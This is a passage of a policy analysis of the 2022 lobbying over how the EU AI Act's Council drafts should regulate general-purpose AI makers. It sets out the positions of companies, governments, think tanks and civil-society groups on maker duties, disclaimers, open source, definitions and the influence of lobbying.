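The Slovenian text placed no duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, so they had little to object to until the French presidency reopened the question. In April 2022, a month before the French draft, Google vice president Marian Croak said at a Politico conference that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) recounts the speech and the lobbying that followed, partly from documents that EU institutions released on request. Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

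Microsoft, OpenAI, several trade associations and the US government made similar arguments later in 2022. Their opponents were digital-rights groups, the Mozilla Foundation (the non-profit behind the Firefox browser) and the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies).

### Can a maker answer for uses it cannot foresee?

The companies mainly argued that duties should depend on what an AI system is used for. On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, led a joint statement in which ten associations wrote that covering general-purpose AI would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and put "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI. Google had told the Commission in July that makers of general-purpose AI would find some of the requirements difficult or impossible to meet, including those on data and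 transparency. Microsoft went further in a letter to the Czech presidency, claiming that nobody could meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose.

US officials made a narrower version of the argument in an informal position paper, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*. They wrote that a supplier may not know who later uses its system or in what setting, so it cannot always keep its risk assessment up to date. OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) made it public in the Time magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use its capabilities in high-risk ways.

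This was a strong objection to the French Article 4b, which required makers to treat every possible high-risk use as if they had intended it. Some independent writers shared the objection. In *Proposed EU AI Act*, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) welcomed the Slovenian exemption because they did not see how anyone could assess harm to people without considering how a system is used. But they also thought general-purpose systems might be the most efficient place to regulate, since so many other systems derive from them.

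Microsoft's version is much harder to defend. A maker can describe its training data, measure its model's errors and protect the model against attack without knowing its customers. Makers can also foresee some uses. In its own paper, OpenAI described how it banned images of specific individuals and developed tools to detect AI-generated pictures, so it had already identified likely misuse. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Time that OpenAI boasted about such measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

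The other side replied that downstream companies know even less about the model. The Future of Life Institute first commented on the law in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (August 2021), before the Council had drafted anything on the subject. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) made the case in detail. The paper said that one flaw in a model can affect hundreds of products, and cited GPT-3's bias against Muslims. It also drew on ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, which had warned that small European companies might find it technically impossible to bring someone else's model into line with the law. Even with the maker's help, ALLAI said, these companies would depend on the maker completely and have no proper means of redress if the model caused damage.

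On 25 October 2022, Access Now, European Digital Rights and eight other groups (2022) told members of the European Parliament in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* that downstream users usually cannot control the model, process its training data or learn why its designers made their choices. Malgieri and Tiani (2021) had raised a related concern in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, a week after the Slovenian text. They expected the exemption to ease burdens on developers but feared it would leave gaps in protection and fewer duties at the design stage.

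In the job-applicant case, the firm can see that its tool ranks women lower but cannot repair the model, so the reply is right about who can fix such a fault. But that does not show the maker could meet every requirement. The ten groups wanted makers to meet all of them, while users would handle human oversight, logs and extra tests for their particular use. The Future of Life Institute asked for less. It wanted makers to comply fully with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but with the others only "to the fullest extent possible", and it wanted an outside body to check compliance before sale. The institute did not explain how that body would judge whether training data suited uses that nobody had yet chosen.

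Engler and Renda (2022) took a middle position in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, published in September by the Brussels think tank CEPS. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the study, but the conclusions were not the institute's. Engler and Renda started from the economic principle that a duty should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. They then distinguished between who can most easily detect a risk and who can act on it. Because the maker may understand only the model, and the company that deploys it only the setting, neither can manage the risks alone and they need to share information.

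Engler and Renda therefore proposed that makers state which uses they had planned for, which they considered unsafe and how customers could reduce the risks. Makers could also sign a voluntary code of conduct. Engler and Renda were particularly critical of access through an API, which lets customers send data to a model and receive its output without seeing the model itself. They thought a company that built a high-risk product this way would rarely be able to meet the Act's requirements, even with the French duties on makers. They wanted the law to encourage makers to hand over the model with its documentation, or else require them to work closely with the downstream company before and after the product went on sale.

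The weak part of this plan is the voluntary code, which gives the downstream firm nothing if the maker does not sign. Engler and Renda left open whether the market would produce enough information by itself. The Mozilla Foundation took a firmer position in 2022. It wanted the law to place each obligation on the company best able to meet it, and it opposed holding general-purpose systems to a lower standard just because they did not fit the Commission's scheme. On information, the Council's binding duty to cooperate was closer to Mozilla's position than to a voluntary code.

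### Could a maker escape with a disclaimer?

Under the exclusion clause, a provider avoided the main duties if it ruled out high-risk uses in good faith. According to minutes that Schyns quotes, the Commission told Google that an exemption was possible if the provider "states that the system cannot be used for high-risk". The quoted sentence does not mention good faith. Schyns presents the clause as a possible loophole, but according to the same minutes, it worried Google. The published extract gives no reason. Google may have wanted to keep customers in high-risk fields, or may have doubted that it could meet the conditions.

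Engler and Renda thought the conditions on misuse made the clause harder to use than it first appeared. They noted that open-source developers might find these conditions more difficult to meet than companies that sell access through an API.

In an August 2022 article for the Brookings Institution, Engler concluded that open-source developers could not use the clause because they would have to prevent misuse. This reading was too strict, since the French draft required action only against misuse that the maker had detected or heard about, and the September draft required only a proportionate response. A developer who learned of misuse might have satisfied the rule by issuing a public warning or changing later versions, although no authority ever had to rule on this.

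After the Council had adopted its position, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and other researchers argued in a statement with more than 50 signatories that a standard legal disclaimer should never release the original developer from responsibility. They reasoned that companies further down the chain lack the access and resources to deal with every risk.

The good-faith test would have stopped crude evasion, such as a maker ruling out recruitment in its terms and then advertising to recruitment firms. But it could have done little about a maker that avoided finding out what its customers were doing.

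An honest exclusion of high-risk uses could also have kept products out of Europe. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, warned before the ministers' meeting of 6 December that the rules would cut Europe off from products that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. It did not mention the exclusion clause, but the clause makes the warning more plausible, because refusing high-risk customers would often have cost a maker less than helping them comply.

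### Open source and small firms

Slovenia's draft had exempted open-source systems along with all other general-purpose AI, but the French draft covered them. Alex Engler argued against this change in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*, published by Brookings on 24 August 2022. He said extra duties on the developers of open models would protect few people, because the Act would already apply to a company that used such a model for hiring. He also said the duties would discourage developers from publishing models. Developers would have to worry about how regulators in each member state read the law, and a company whose product had caused harm might sue them to shift the blame.

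Engler feared that large companies would gain more control over the technology as a result, and that researchers would have fewer models to examine. One of his examples was BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages that more than 900 researchers had developed on a French government supercomputer. Brookings disclosed that Google was one of its donors, but Engler wanted open models to weaken large companies' control of the field, so his argument did not simply serve Google's interests.

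The ten trade associations argued along the same lines, but less carefully. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) quotes their claim that the French proposal would bind open-source developers at every phase of development, whether or not they put a system on the market. But the Council's text exempted systems used only for research and development. As Engler and Renda pointed out, the real difficulty was that this exemption ended on release, because publishing a model counted as putting it on the market.

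Engler's Brookings article did not discuss the draft's exemption for small and medium-sized companies, which would have covered many small developers. A loose collaboration of 900 people might not have qualified, because the exemption was for enterprises.

The civil-society groups wanted the same duties to apply however a model reached its users, and listed BLOOM among the systems they meant. Mozilla, which develops open-source software, wanted the law to take account of a model's openness but did not ask for a blanket exemption. Engler and Renda did ask for one, covering anyone who published the complete model under an open-source licence but not companies that only gave free access through an API.

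A downstream firm can test and retrain a model it has downloaded, which is an advantage over using an API. But the download does not normally include the training data, so the firm might not be able to trace a bias against women to its source. The exemption would also have covered large companies, since Google and OpenAI had published earlier language models openly. Requiring a short description of the training data would have helped the firm without asking developers to predict every use. Engler and Renda called such documentation very valuable but did not make it a condition of their exemption.

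Small companies also disagreed about whom the rules would hurt. Allied for Startups' *AI Act & startups* (2 December 2022) warned that compliance costs would keep new companies from making general-purpose systems and leave start-ups with fewer suppliers. The association added that a start-up may be a maker, downstream provider and user at once. It also said the Czech text required all general-purpose AI to meet most of the Act's requirements before sale, whatever the risk. This was wrong, because the requirements covered only systems with a possible high-risk use and would not apply until an implementing act was adopted, and most start-ups making such systems would have been exempt.

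The European Digital SME Alliance, another association of small technology companies, took the opposite view. Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign the BSA letter. The alliance advised them not to, since it saw no benefit for small companies. According to Schyns, leaving general-purpose AI out of the law would have shifted compliance work onto small companies. Schyns also reports that Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sponsor Allied for Startups. Allied for Startups replied that it forms its positions with its start-up members and that sponsors have no vote.

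Each association represented a different group of small companies. Start-ups that train models benefit from lighter duties on makers, while start-ups that build on another company's model benefit from stronger duties on makers. The Council's exemption for small makers helped the first group more.

### Did the definition catch simple tools?

The Council's definition was broad enough to cover a program that only transcribes speech. An authority could use such a program in an asylum interview, so its maker might also have come under Article 4b.

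*A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, October 2022) offered an alternative definition. Three of the five authors were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. The definition, which the ten civil-society groups adopted in their letter, covers systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody "intentionally and specifically" trained them for. GPT-3 qualifies because it learned to write simple computer programs although OpenAI had trained it to process ordinary language. The transcription program qualifies only if someone can adapt it to other tasks.

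*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a summary written for the OECD's AI policy site, quoted the phrase "able to perform" from the older Slovenian draft. Its criticism also applied to France's test of what the provider intends, because the maker of a transcription program does intend it to transcribe.

Engler and Renda drew a similar line. They would not normally call a face-recognition system general-purpose just because both police and shops use it, since it performs one task in two settings. Kazim and colleagues had complained about the Slovenian wording for the same reason. It could be read to cover programs that create deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), which they did not consider general-purpose.

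The alternative definition also had a weakness, because it depended on what the maker had trained the system to do. Gato could perform 604 tasks, all of which its maker, Google's sister company DeepMind, had trained it to do. Under this definition, Gato would count as general-purpose only if it could also do, or learn to do, something else. A regulator would need the maker's training records to check this.

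The AI Now Institute and its co-signatories preferred the Council's broad definition, arguing that rules limited to chatbots and language models would soon be out of date. But the Council could have required a system to perform more than one kind of task. This would have excluded most single-function tools while leaving the law open to new technology beyond language models.

### Did lobbying change the drafts?

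Schyns's documents prove that companies lobbied on this subject and show what they asked for, but they are less informative about the Council. Minutes of 17 May 2022 record that some governments welcomed the French rules while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law. Governments were therefore already divided two months before Google sent its July paper. Google sent that paper to the Commission, not to the presidency, which was writing the text.

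The dates help to rule out some claims about influence:

| Date in 2022 | Demand | Council drafts |
|---|---|---|
| May | Future of Life Institute: duties for makers and an outside assessment | France proposed duties on 13 May, but with self-assessment |
| 11 July | Google: no high-risk requirements for makers | The July draft kept the requirements; the September draft postponed them |
| September | OpenAI: general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default | The 23 September draft kept the test of possible high-risk use |
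| September or October | U.S. Government: a different split of duties in Articles 4a and 4b | The 23 September draft changed how Article 4b applied |
| 27 September | BSA and nine other associations: reject the proposals | The presidency had issued its redraft four days earlier and kept Title IA to the end |
| 25 October | Ten civil-society groups: all the high-risk requirements for makers | The final text included them, but only through an implementing act |
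| 2 December | Allied for Startups: reconsider covering general-purpose AI | The ambassadors had approved the final text on 18 November |

The date of the American paper is uncertain. Schyns places it in September, but the published file is dated 24 October. US officials wrote that the first part of the latest Czech redraft had not changed Articles 4a and 4b, and urged the presidency to reconsider them in the second part. The second part appears to be the draft of 23 September. If the presidency received the paper in October, US officials were asking for changes to articles it had already altered. If the paper arrived before 23 September, it could have influenced the draft, but the presidency had very little time to respond.

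US officials also asked the presidency to delete Article 4b(5) and the exclusion clause if these forced makers to disclose trade secrets or let others use them. The request was odd, because the exclusion clause relieved makers of duties and required no disclosure. The Council kept both provisions.

OpenAI's apparent successes came mostly in the Parliament. Perrigo reports that lawmakers dropped an amendment OpenAI had opposed and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, but the article's "final text" is the Parliament's position of June 2023. The Council's July 2022 draft already had a similar rule for outputs of minor importance, two months before OpenAI sent its paper.

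On its web page about the report, Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) claims that the lobbying "generated the desired results", because both the Council and the Parliament had postponed the question. Schyns is more cautious in the report itself, acknowledging that secrecy makes it hard to establish what happened in the Council. The postponement gave makers the extra time they wanted. But most of them had asked for no rules, and the Council kept Title IA and potentially applied more requirements than France had. BusinessEurope was still objecting on the eve of adoption.

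The presidency also had its own reasons to postpone the details. It had used implementing acts for other disputes in July, and it wanted to fit the requirements to general-purpose systems, which addressed a problem that Google, Engler and Renda all saw. A draft that resembles an earlier demand therefore doesn't prove that the demand caused it, and the same is true of campaigners' demands. France's draft resembled the Future of Life Institute's proposal in several ways, including registration and three new articles numbered 4a to 4c, but the institute wrote in its own paper that the presidency was already considering the move to Article 4a.

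Schyns counted 1,012 recorded meetings about AI between the Parliament and 551 lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had the most, with 28, and companies and trade associations together accounted for 56%. No comparable record exists for the Council, because its diplomats do not have to declare such meetings. The French and Czech representations in Brussels did not answer Schyns's request for comment.
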